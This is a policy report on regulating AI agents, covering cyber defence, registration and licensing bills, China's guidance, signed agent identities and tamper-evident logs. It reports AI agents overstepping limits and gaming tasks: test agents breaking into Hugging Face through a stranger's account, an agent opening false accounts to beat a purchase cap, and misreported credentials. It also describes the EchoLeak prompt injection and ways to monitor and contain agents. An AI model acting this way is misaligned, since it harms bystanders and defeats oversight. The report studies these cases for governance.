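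To limit such mistakes, Roberto Baldoni, former head of Italy's cybersecurity agency, proposes in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that governments approve certain defensive actions in advance, such as blocking a connection or suspending an agent. Companies could take narrow, reversible steps on systems they control, but would need government permission to enter anyone else's.

This boundary matters because the US strategy also encourages private companies to disrupt attackers' networks. In August a presidential memorandum opened the way for approved companies to surveil foreign criminal groups, with written government permission for each operation. Retaliation is much riskier than surveillance. OpenAI's agents relayed part of their July traffic through a stranger's account, so a defensive agent that struck back at the apparent source could have hit a bystander. The Congressional Research Service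 also asks who would approve the targets of private operations and what legal protection the companies would have.

### The European variant

Europeans who want stronger cyber defence also worry about depending on American models. In a July 2026 paper for Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni and Pawlak recommend real-time monitoring of agents, investment in AI defences and less reliance on US developers.

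They argue that monitoring is needed because approving an agent once, before it goes on sale, proves little about how it will behave later. An agent that passes a security test today may act differently next month, after its operator connects it to a new tool or it reads a hostile document. They want operators to limit what agents can do, record their actions, report failures and suspend an agent whose behaviour changes. Unlike most American supporters of standards, they also want minimum security requirements for agents in critical sectors. Their proposal is therefore only partly voluntary and places more of the burden on the organisations that use agents.

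On defence, they advise the EU to use AI to detect intruders sooner, keep spare systems and restore essential services quickly, so that an attacker gains less from causing disruption. They advise against copying American or Chinese offensive programmes.

June's US export-control order was a good reason to worry about dependence on American models, since it also cut off any European organisation that used the two Anthropic models for defence. But replacing American models would take years. The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act in June that would support advanced AI projects, but Csernatoni and Pawlak expect its adoption and implementation to be slow as well. A hospital that gave up American models now might have to rely on weaker ones. A more practical first step would be to keep an open-weight model ready as a backup, like the one Hugging Face used in July.

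### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

The approach depends on agents helping defenders at least as much as attackers. Defenders have some natural advantages. A software maker can run an agent on its own source code before release, while an attacker often has to probe the finished product from outside. One fix also protects every customer who installs it.

In late 2024 Google's researchers announced that an AI agent had found a previously unknown, exploitable flaw in widely used software. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in March 2026 that agents were already searching for unknown flaws, including in popular open-source projects. In April Anthropic gave companies that maintain critical software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, early access to Mythos Preview so that they could fix weaknesses before others had similar models. In June Anthropic extended access to another 150 organisations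 in 15 countries.

However, a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Suppose a software company releases a fix on 1 March, and a hospital needs until 30 March to check that it works with its equipment. A criminal's agent compares the old and new versions and has a working attack by 3 March. The hospital is then exposed for 27 days to a flaw that criminals might not have found on their own. This example is invented, but real delays have been longer. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017 for the flaw that the WannaCry attack exploited two months later, but the attack still disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England.

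Installing every fix immediately is also dangerous. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. As agents find more flaws, organisations will have to choose more often between delaying a fix and installing it without full testing.

Defensive agents can give attackers a way into the systems they protect. Crovitz and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that researchers found in 2025. An attacker could hide instructions in an ordinary-looking email, and when Copilot read them, it would send private data to the attacker's server. Antivirus software and firewalls did not help, because the attack consisted only of text. Defensive agents also have to read text written by attackers, and they may be able to cancel logins across an entire organisation.

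Staff shortages could make AI tools more useful to defenders, but also harder to use well. R Street cites an estimate that the world is short of more than 4 million cybersecurity workers, so a tool that sorts alerts overnight would be most useful where few people are available to sort them. But someone still has to set the tool up, test the fixes and deal with mistakes. Csernatoni and Pawlak identify hospitals, utilities and local governments as likely weak points because they have less technical capacity. Fattahi (2026) argues in *Trump's Cyber Strategy* that deep cuts at CISA, the US cyber defence agency, have reduced the government's ability to carry out its own strategy.

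The claim that defenders gain as much as attackers is therefore plausible for a large software or cloud company, but doubtful for a small town. Money for installing fixes and restoring systems would probably help the town more than early access to the newest model. Access does matter to specialist investigators, whose requests can look like an attacker's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) proposes a standard way to decide who gets advanced cyber capabilities. With such a standard in place, Hugging Face might not have had to search for a model that would help.

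### Whether voluntary standards can bind anyone

Careless companies may ignore a voluntary standard, but supporters can reply that a standard often becomes compulsory in practice once customers or insurers demand it. Card networks already make shops follow a private security standard, although no US federal law requires it. In the early 2020s, after large losses from ransomware, many insurers began refusing cyber cover to companies that did not require a second login step.

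Procurement could work the same way for agents. Crovitz and colleagues want the Pentagon to buy AI only from developers that protect their training data, staff access and data centres against sabotage. A large developer would probably apply many of these measures to its whole business instead of maintaining a separate system for one customer.

But the Pentagon's conditions apply only to its suppliers, which no longer include every leading developer. A government can also use its buying power to weaken safeguards. In February 2026 the US defence secretary demanded unrestricted military access to Claude, according to Csernatoni and Pawlak. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous lethal targeting or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

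Insurance has a different weakness, because insurers need past claims to work out which precautions reduce losses, and there are still few public records of losses from agents. An insurer could start by requiring familiar measures, such as spending caps and limited access, but would have little basis for deciding how much each should lower the premium. Many users will also never buy such cover. The owner of the repair shop in Brazil, for example, is unlikely to insure an agent that orders pump seals.

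Neither method binds a criminal who runs an open-weight model on his own machine. The supporters' best answer is that standards can still protect his targets, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good security practice would have stopped nearly all the recent attacks it had seen. To deal with careless developers, Crovitz and colleagues want to use procurement and also have Congress authorise minimum security standards for all large AI developers, including those that do not sell to the government.

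## The case for registering or licensing agents

Minimum security standards for developers have little force unless a regulator knows who the developers are and can refuse those that fall short. Supporters of registration and licensing want governments to have this information and authority before an agent does harm. Victims can sue only afterwards, and they may not be able to find out whose agent harmed them.

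### Four schemes that share a name

Registration puts an agent or its provider on an official list, with or without prior checks. In political debate, people often use "licensing" to mean registration and certification as well as true licences, although these schemes bind different parties.

| Scheme | Who applies | What a refusal does | What a refusal leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing an agent | Whoever offers or runs the agent | Little by itself; a bare list turns away only false or incomplete entries, but websites may shut out agents that are not on it | Any website that doesn't check the list |
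| Certifying an agent | The provider, to a testing body | Denies that product a certificate | Sale without a certificate, unless the law or customers demand one |
| Licensing a provider | The company that offers agents to users | Bars the company from offering any agent in that market | The underlying model, which other companies can still use |
| Licensing a developer | The company that trains the model | Bars it from training or releasing the model | Models that people have already downloaded |

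In the pump seals case, the Japanese company might have used a list to find out whom to call while its ordering system was failing. A certifier might have refused to certify an agent that opens false accounts to get around a limit. Under a provider licence, a regulator could have stopped the provider from selling any agents after the third or fourth such complaint. Schemes further down the table could prevent more harm, but they would also do more damage if the regulator is wrong.

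### Senator Warner's bill

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI named its models as the source of the Hugging Face break-in, U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act. AGENT stands for Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer, and the bill is mainly about access. The details below come from the discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* that Warner published on 29 June. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in the introduced bill.

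Under the draft, every user of a large online platform could appoint an agent to shop, post and change settings there on the same terms as the user. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It would have to maintain a separate software interface for these agents. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, gives the example of an Amazon customer who uses an agent of her choice. If she preferred Amazon's Alexa, it would have to put her interests ahead of Amazon's.

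In exchange, the agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, before the agent used the interface. People who run an agent only for themselves would also count as providers. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they meet its terms. The FTC or a certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft doesn't make clear whether the agent could use the platforms in the meantime.

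Agents would owe their users duties like those of a trustee, and no contract could waive them. An agent could not benefit at its user's expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. It could use her data only for the service she asked for. It would have to keep a real-time record of its actions for her. It could not pass her authority to another company's agent without her specific consent.

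If an agent violated these duties, the FTC could remove its provider from the register. It could also seek penalties from the provider, and would count each affected user as a separate violation. Penalties for breaking an FTC rule can exceed $50,000 per violation, so a breach that affected 10,000 users could in theory cost a provider more than $500 million.

Independent bodies could certify agents. A certified agent would be presumed to meet its duties unless the FTC rebutted this with evidence. To limit conflicts of interest, the FTC could not recognise a certifier that gets most of its revenue from a single agent provider or large platform.

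### Who gains from the bill

The bill's official purpose is to promote competition and make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, argues that startups could then compete on equal terms with the biggest technology companies. In practice, the bill would restrain platforms at least as much as agents.

A platform could still block an agent whose provider had not registered, whose user had withdrawn consent, that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or that failed the platform's published security standards. But it would have to report the reason to the FTC and give the provider provisionally 14 days to fix the problem. The provider could appeal, and the FTC could order the platform to let the agent in if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. A platform with its own agent would have to give rival agents equivalent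 access.

Platforms could also charge for heavy traffic or cap it. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) mentions an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour, which is close to what the agent in the pump seals case did. This rule would not protect the Japanese shop, which is far too small to count as a large platform.

The bill could matter most for banks. Its definition of an online provider includes personal finance, and JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America each have more than 50 million customers. If the bill covers them, the two banks, which refused agents in October, would have to admit registered agents that meet reasonable security standards. This may explain why the American Fintech Council, whose members compete with the large banks, supports the bill. But it is doubtful that the FTC could enforce this duty, because existing law puts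 banks outside the agency's authority and the draft expressly lifts the agency's usual limits only for common carriers such as telephone companies.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill also does not address agents that control the user's own browser and deal with the site as if they were the user. Perplexity's Comet, the subject of Amazon's lawsuit, works roughly this way. A provider that disliked the new duties could keep working through the user's browser and risk being sued.

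### Losses that the bill leaves where they fall

The duties protect the agent's user and do little for anyone else. An agent that opened dozens of false accounts to get pump seals for its owner would arguably have served her loyally. The shop could complain to a regulator but would get no compensation under the bill.

The user's position is also unclear. Davis Wright Tremaine imagines a customer who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. The bill does not allocate that loss among the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider, or settle when an agent can legally commit its user to a contract. The buyer who lost $2,900 on a hijacked camera purchase would still depend on the old distinction between authorised and unauthorised payments.

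Instead, the draft has the FTC set up a working group of nine agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes by agents. The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government, but not consumers' losses. A register could still help a victim indirectly by naming a company to sue and ensuring that a record exists. The user could ask for that record, but she could also have told the agent to delete it, and the draft gives the shop no right to see it.

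### China's guidance on agents

Chinese government guidance describes what a register of agents might contain but does not require anyone to join one. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that three bodies, including the country's internet regulator, issued the guidance on 8 May 2026. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, officials are to "explore" registration platforms. These would manage agents' digital identities and let people and other agents search for them. They would also record each agent's stated capabilities, its developer, how it is deployed, the protocols it uses and its compliance certificates.

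The guidance sets no deadline for such platforms and no penalty for staying off them. It does not create a central register or name anyone to run one. Registration appears in a passage on building an "intelligent internet" in which agents find and deal with one another, so its main purpose is closer to that of a directory than that of a permit.

A separate passage of the guidance sets controls according to how agents are used. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to apply filing requirements, testing and product recalls under existing law. For entertainment and office work, the guidance relies on companies to assess themselves, report information and follow platform rules. An agent that orders spare parts would probably fall into this lighter category.

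China has a binding scheme for generative AI services, a related product. Companies must file services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and a company that builds an app on an already filed model must register the app with a local office. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Each app must display its model's name and filing number. A public-facing agent could fall under these rules today, but as a generative AI service rather than as an agent.

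Chinese bodies have added to the guidance since May. In June, China adopted its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives each agent a "digital ID card" (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a voluntary pact on trust, security and user protection (ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact*, 2026).

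A stricter step may have followed two days later. China News Service's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026) reported that the industry ministry would tighten control over which agent devices may connect to networks. Winzheng's *MIIT Notice No. 42* (2026) describes a compulsory identity code for devices sold with a preinstalled agent. If that account is right, China is closer to compulsory registration for phones and computers than for agents that run in data centres.

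### A legal entity for each agent

A register of agents helps assign blame only if each entry corresponds to something a court can act against. In *How to Count AIs*, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that agents don't meet this condition, because nobody can say where one agent ends and another begins. An agent can copy itself, run on several models at once or stop existing when its task is done.

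Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a purchasing agent, and one of them orders $20,000 of goods and never pays. If each copy counts as a separate agent, the seller has a claim against a program that owned nothing and stopped running an hour later. If everything that runs on the same model counts as one agent, the purchasing copy is the same defendant as unrelated programs, such as a hospital's scheduling assistant and a criminal's hacking tool.

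One proposal aims to connect every action to a human who answers for it, and to sort AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty reaches the unit responsible and can change what it does next. For both tasks, it recommends the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a registered legal entity that people own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

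The seller would then sue the A-corp, and the number of copies would no longer matter. If the A-corp held $50,000, it would pay the $20,000, and all 1,000 copies would share the remaining $30,000. The paper predicts that agents would sort themselves into A-corps whose members act as a unit, because an AI system that controls an A-corp's money has a reason to keep out systems that might waste it or pursue different goals.

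This last step is speculative because it assumes that agents protect their resources consistently, whereas the agents at Hugging Face took risks for a test score that the break-in could not improve. The more ordinary part of the proposal is easier to defend, since ship registers and company registers have long given creditors something to sue. But an owner could put $100 into an A-corp and let it run up $20,000 in debts. Lawmakers would have to require minimum capital or insurance, or make owners pay the debts the A-corp can't, and a small business might then prefer to use an agent in its own name.

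### Licences for frontier developers

Warner cited the Hugging Face incident when he presented his bills, but the AI AGENT Act would not have applied to it. OpenAI's agents had no outside user and did not ask for access through an interface. They came from a model that OpenAI was still testing, so a requirement to get permission could have stopped them only if it covered the company's work before release.

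Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, is among the best-known supporters of such licences. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024, he, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues wrote that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable future systems that might escape human control. They also wrote that governments should be able to halt development when a model shows worrying abilities, and to require security that could withstand a state's hackers.

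The main idea is to reverse the burden of proof. Today, a regulator usually has to show that a project is dangerous or illegal to stop it. Bengio and his co-authors want the developer to show in advance that it can keep the risks within acceptable limits, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, and the regulator could refuse it or attach conditions.

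OpenAI's test suggests what conditions a licence could set. A licence for a model trained to find security flaws could require a sealed test environment, live monitoring and an automatic stop when an agent reaches the internet. Under these conditions, the alert of 27 June would have ended the test two weeks before the attack, or OpenAI would have risked its licence by continuing. The company has since adopted similar controls itself. Licensing would keep it from dropping them under commercial pressure and would apply them to its competitors too.

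The president's pre-release reviews, which delayed GPT-5.6, already give the US government a loose version of this power. A second Warner bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would require testing before deployment, led by the National Security Agency, and create a public registry of frontier models. Its summary describes a process to determine risk but does not mention a power to refuse a release. Like the president's reviews, the bill's testing would come too late for a model that does damage during internal tests. The best argument for Bengio's proposal is that it covers that period.

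### Effects on competition

Any approval process favours companies that can spread its cost over many customers. If testing an agent costs $100,000, a provider with a million users pays 10 cents per user, while one with a thousand users pays $100. A 2015 White House review of occupational licensing reported that licensing raised prices by 3 to 16% in the research it covered, and that most studies found no gain in quality.

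However, registration has also opened markets. Goodman compares Warner's bill with the *Carterfone* decision of 1968, in which US regulators ruled that the telephone monopoly had to let customers attach other companies' equipment. The monopoly then required a protective device between that equipment and its network. In the 1970s the regulators replaced this requirement with a public register. Any manufacturer whose equipment met the technical rules could list it, and customers could plug it straight in. Small manufacturers gained because their equipment was now judged by an official test rather than by their largest competitor.

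Warner's register would work in a similar way. A startup that has to persuade each large platform separately can fail because one refuses, and the bill would give it one process and a right of appeal. The bill would probably help small providers if the FTC accepts self-declaration and keeps fees low. The per-user penalties could still deter some of them, and a hobbyist who runs an agent only for herself gets little in return for the paperwork. The right of access may also be slow to take effect, as Goodman notes that the EU has struggled to enforce similar duties against Meta and Apple.

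Frontier licences would affect far fewer companies, and a safety case costs little compared with training a leading model. The greater worry is that the leading companies would shape the conditions in their own favour. Critics raised this in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. Developers of open-weight models would be most at risk from such conditions, because they could never promise to withdraw a model after release. Supporters answer that a high threshold would spare smaller developers. It would do so only while dangerous abilities remain expensive, and they are getting cheaper every few months. A threshold based on tested abilities would last longer than one based on computing power, but every developer near it would need a test.

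### Whether a regulator could do the work

One difficulty is the number of agents. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had 1.5 million of them in January 2026, more than any agency could examine individually. Registering the 17,000 people behind them would be more realistic, but still slow if officials checked every entry. China's filing scheme added 133 services and 224 apps in September and October, and at that pace 17,000 entries would take about eight years. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figures also depend on how many companies applied, but it suggests that a register of everyone who runs an agent would have to rely on self-declaration, and that officials should reserve their checks for large providers.

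The FTC has little more than a thousand employees for all of its consumer protection and competition work, so Warner would let certifiers do much of the vetting. But Goodman doubts that anyone yet has the technical means to check what the bill requires. An agent's actions can be recorded, but there is no reliable way to explain why it took them, and when several agents interact it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of them. She does not consider this a fatal objection, since a legal requirement can push companies to develop better auditing, but the first certificates would rest on weak tests.

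The UK government's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers in the world, yet agents in one of its tests targeted real people. A licensing office would have to judge developers' containment plans with fewer specialists than the developers employ.

Goodman's political objection may be harder to answer. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to dismiss the heads of independent agencies, so the FTC now has less protection from the White House. An administration could use the register to favour friendly companies or remove hostile ones. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes this a practical concern. Publishing the reasons for each removal and allowing a quick appeal to a court would reduce the danger. The draft requires public reports when a platform refuses an agent, but it leaves the procedure for removals to the FTC itself.

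### What a listing proves

Users may assume that a registered agent is safe. Many people made a similar mistake with the padlock that browsers showed next to a web address. They took it as a sign of an honest site, but it meant only that the connection was encrypted. By 2021, more than 80% of phishing sites had one, according to the Anti-Phishing Working Group.

Paid certification can be worse than none. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, apparently because dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal. In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping its promised annual checks more than 1,000 times. Warner's rule that no certifier may depend on a single customer would reduce the pressure any one provider could put on a certifier. But certifiers would still depend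 on fees from providers as a group, and a lenient certifier would attract more providers.

Agents are also harder to certify than telephones or websites, because an agent that meets the rules may stop meeting them when its model or tools change. A telephone that met the rules in 1977 still met them a year later. Warner's draft asks certifiers to reassess agents periodically but does not require a reassessment after a change of model or tools. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, its registration rules might not be ready until March 2028, and the first evaluation could end in late August of that year. By then the agent might run on a different model from the one in the application.

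A prompt injection can make even a well-tested agent act against its user. Davis Wright Tremaine asks whether compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. A hijacked agent would use the official interface with a valid registration, and a platform might examine it less closely than an unregistered one.

Defenders can best reply that a register can be useful without proving safety. Car registration lets the police find the owner after a crash, even though it does not show that the driver is careful. A register of providers could do the same for agents, and a company removed from it would lose its customers on the largest platforms. This supports a simple list with reliable contact details and fast removal. It is a weaker argument for the phrase "trusted, secure AI agents", which Warner's office uses for its registry, or for a certificate that gives the provider a legal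 advantage before anyone has shown that the tests work.

### Where the US bills stand

The Senate sent S. 5051 to its Commerce Committee on the day Senator Mark Warner introduced it. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) presented the bill as part of a package with the Secure AI Development Act. Neither bill has become law, nor has the Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking by agents.

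Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. A member of the new Congress would have to reintroduce them, and they would start again in committee. In 2019, Warner proposed a law to open large social media platforms to competing services, but Congress never adopted it.

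## The case for agent identities and activity logs

A register of the companies behind agents doesn't help a website tell whether a visitor is a listed company's agent, an impostor or a person. Supporters of agent identities want each agent to carry instantly verifiable proof of which agent it is and who is responsible for it. They also want activity logs that investigators can trust. The cryptography for both has existed for decades. People disagree mainly about who should hold the information and who would no longer be able to go online anonymously.

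### How a website could check an agent

The basic tool is the digital signature. A signer has two linked numbers, called keys, and keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since.

Suppose the Japanese parts company accepted orders only from agents with a signed identity. An order from the repair shop in Brazil might then go like this:

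1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys for the agent and signs a statement that the public key belongs to an agent it runs. This statement is the agent's identity.
2. The shop owner signs a permission for that agent to buy pump seals, spend up to $200 and stop on Friday at six. In practice she would tap a button and her phone would produce the signature. Her bank or the provider has to vouch that the key on her phone is hers.
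3. The agent's software sends the order with both documents. It also signs the order with the agent's secret key, so that a thief who has only copied the documents can't use them.
4. The company's website checks all the signatures, and checks that the permission names this agent and covers this product, price and time.
5. The website looks up whether anyone has revoked either document. The provider can cancel the identity, for example after a theft of the agent's key. The owner can cancel the permission and leave the identity in place.

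Companies already use signatures to identify agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every request it sends to a website (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), and Cloudflare verifies signed requests from agents using keys that their operators publish. A signature from ChatGPT's agent shows that the request came from that agent, but not what the user allowed it to do.

*Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) gives an example of the missing permission. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, sells this kind of system. The sample permission lets an agent place orders at one shop but not access the shop's administrative pages or pass the permission on. It works only between 8:00 and 20:00 Zurich time, expires after three months and includes an address where a website can check whether it has been revoked. It allows up to 20 transactions an hour, each of up to 250,000 USDC, a token worth about a dollar.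 At those limits an agent could spend 5 million USDC an hour, so a signed permission protects its owner only if she sets sensible limits.

### What a valid signature proves

If all the checks succeed, they show which provider vouches for the agent and what the user approved, but not whether the agent will behave well. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. A prompt injection also leaves the agent's identity and permission unchanged, so a hijacked agent would still pass every check, although it could not exceed limits that the website enforces.

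The best argument for agent identities is that even when they don't prevent bad behaviour, they give the victim someone to contact and a precise way to refuse service. In the pump seals case, an identity would not have stopped the agent from trying to open dozens of accounts. But if each account had come with a permission from the same owner, the website could have refused to sell the third seal. It could also have blocked that one agent instead of every visitor from the Irish data centre, and contacted the provider during the six hours of failure.

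If a provider runs a thousand copies of an agent with the same keys, a website can't tell them apart. Giving each copy its own keys solves this but creates many identities that last only seconds. Hadfield and colleagues want identity systems to record when someone copies, splits or merges agents, and to work for agents that exist "for 20 milliseconds or 20 years". Credential theft is easier to deal with. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so a thief can't use them elsewhere.

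### When one agent hands work to another

Suppose the owner lets her agent spend $500 on getting the seals to Brazil. Her agent lets a freight company's agent spend up to $150 of that on shipping, and the freight agent lets a third agent spend $30 on a customs fee. The customs website should receive all three permissions. It can then check that the holder of each one signed the next, and that none allows more than the one before it.

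Otsuka and colleagues call this narrowing "scope attenuation". If the customs agent presented a permission to spend $300, the website would reject it, because the freight agent's own limit was lower. If the owner cancelled her original permission, the other two would also stop working, as long as the website checked every permission in the chain.

However, narrowing each permission does not limit total spending. The owner's agent could permit two freight agents to spend $400 each. Both permissions would be within the $500 limit, and each website would receive a valid chain, but together the agents could spend $800. Somebody who sees all the payments, such as the owner's bank, has to keep a running total.

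OAuth handles a single handover of authority well, but Otsuka and colleagues found in April 2026 that no deployed standard could verify a longer chain of handovers. They consider this the central gap in accountability. Kroehl's format supports chains, but it works only with companies that adopt it. Many organisations can't yet trace even a single handover to a particular agent. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. When agents share a key, a signature can't show which of them acted.

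A signed chain might have interrupted the attack on Hugging Face, where one agent paused until another posted "GO" on the message board. If the surrounding software had required a signed permission before running code on an outside computer, the message would have failed because the agent that posted it had no permission to give. The software would have to check for the permission, since the model accepted the message without any proof.

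### Logs that reveal tampering

A digital signature shows who sent a request but not why. The agent's provider holds the records that could explain, for example, why the agent opened dozens of accounts, and the victim may want to sue that provider.

A tamper-evident log lets outsiders detect later changes. It stores a check value next to each entry and calculates that value from the new entry and the previous check value:

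h(i) = H(h(i−1), e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, h(i) is its check value, and H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number of fixed length. The chain starts from an agreed value, h(0). Each check value depends on the one before, so changing an entry also changes the later check values.

For example, an agent's log might record how many accounts it opened in each of three hours: 2, 30 and 4. A toy rule can stand in for a real hash function. It multiplies the previous check value by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 50, the check values are 52 (7 × 50 + 2 = 352), 94 (7 × 52 + 30 = 394) and 62 (7 × 94 + 4 = 662). Later, someone at the provider changes the 30 to 1.

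| Hour | Accounts in the original log | Original check value | Accounts after the change | Recalculated check value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 52 | 2 | 52 |
| 2 | 30 | 94 | 1 | 65 |
| 3 | 4 | 62 | 4 | 59 |

An investigator who repeats the calculation gets 59 at the end instead of 62. With the toy rule, a forger could restore the 62 by also changing the last entry from 4 to 7. A real hash function such as SHA-256 produces a number so long and hard to predict that nobody can practically find a substitute entry that gives the same final number.

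But a forger who controls the whole log could replace the old check values with the new ones, making the log consistent again, so somebody outside the company has to hold the original 62. The provider could send its latest check value to an independent body every hour, without revealing the entries. The forger could still change anything written since the last delivery. The method also can't stop anyone from deleting the log, although the outside copy would show that a log had existed.

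### Who does the recording

The chain protects an entry only after it is written. If an agent writes its own log and leaves out 28 accounts, the check values will still match the false entry. This is a realistic worry because the model in the 2025 spying campaign sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. The recorder must therefore be outside the agent's control. A natural place for it is the software that turns the model's tool calls into actions, as long as the agent can't change that software or its files. Kroehl describes another recorder in the computer's operating system, below the program that runs the agent, which that program can't switch off.

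Even an independent recorder captures only what passes through it. When OpenAI's agents used accounts on outside services in July, a recorder in the test environment could have logged the commands they sent, but not everything their programs then did elsewhere, so investigators would also have needed those services' records. Bengio and colleagues want whoever coordinates a group of agents to keep their records consistent across companies. That works when one company has set up the group, but the provider in the United States and the shop in Japan have no common coordinator.

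Logs detailed enough to be useful also contain sensitive information. Google's guidance, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, is to record an agent's inputs, the tools it uses and their settings, its outputs and, where possible, its reasoning. For an agent that manages a mailbox, this could create a second copy of the owner's private messages, which a hacker might steal. Google therefore treats the logs as something to protect. OpenAI has proposed a simpler record for users, a list of actions they can check afterwards without approving each step.

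Developers could publish totals from their logs without publishing the entries. Hadfield and colleagues propose that developers do this every quarter in "model deployment cards", including how often agents tried to escape their limits or cheated on tasks. Developers probably already have most of these figures, but outsiders would still need a way to check them.

### From research papers to standards

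Alan Chan, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, and his co-authors developed much of this agenda before agents were common. Their *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) argued that society needs to know where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out. It also discussed how these measures could threaten privacy and concentrate power in whoever holds the data. Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* proposed identifiers for individual running copies of a system, because two copies of the same model can have different users and tools.

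*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan, Hadfield and others, moved the focus to shared systems outside the agents and compared them with HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. Bengio and colleagues summarise the purposes of such systems as tracing actions to agents or the people behind them, shaping how agents deal with others, and detecting and repairing harm. Controls outside the agent are useful because they can keep working when the model misbehaves.

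Otsuka and colleagues assessed how far standards had come by April 2026:

| Standard or document | Purpose | Assessment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Identifies a running program | Ready for use | Doesn't cover what the program may do |
| OAuth 2.0 | Gives an app limited access to an account | Partial | Can't follow a chain of handovers |
| Model Context Protocol | Connects agents to tools and data | Partial | Leaves identity to other standards |
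| Agent2Agent | Lets agents find and contact one another | Partial | Leaves permissions to other standards |
| SAML | Signs people in to several services at once | Unsuitable | Assumes a person using a browser |
| NIST's paper on agent identity | Sets out areas for work | A direction only | Gives no instructions for building a system |

Checking who an agent is was therefore the most mature part, well ahead of checking what it may do. By July, Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud had added identity services for agents, and an official Chinese standards committee was working on a common identity code and rules for issuing credentials. In the United States, NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative had made identity one of its subjects.

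Otsuka and colleagues conclude that more engineering alone won't close the remaining gaps. That seems too pessimistic about chains of permission, because signing each handover is well understood and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt the same format. Their conclusion is more convincing for another gap they identify, which is checking whether an action matches what the user meant. A website can use a signature to check that the shop owner allowed a $200 order, but not whether she would have wanted her agent to use dozens of false accounts to get it.

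### Singapore's framework

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. According to Bengio and colleagues, the framework advises organisations to extend identity management to agents so that they can track what each agent does and "establish who holds accountability for each agent". It also recommends giving an agent only the tools it needs. These measures are part of a wider effort to limit the risks before an agent starts work.

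A shipping company with fifty agents, for example, should be able to tell which one cancelled a container and which manager is responsible for that agent. Kroehl writes that the framework requires a verifiable identity and an audit trail for every agent, but the framework is guidance and carries no penalties. It also mainly helps the organisation that runs the agents, and it gives outside victims no right to see the records.

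### What the Stop Rogue AI Act would require

US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make some of these practices a condition of doing business with the government. They announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 9 September. According to Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), most organisations can't reliably tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems, who built them or what they can access.

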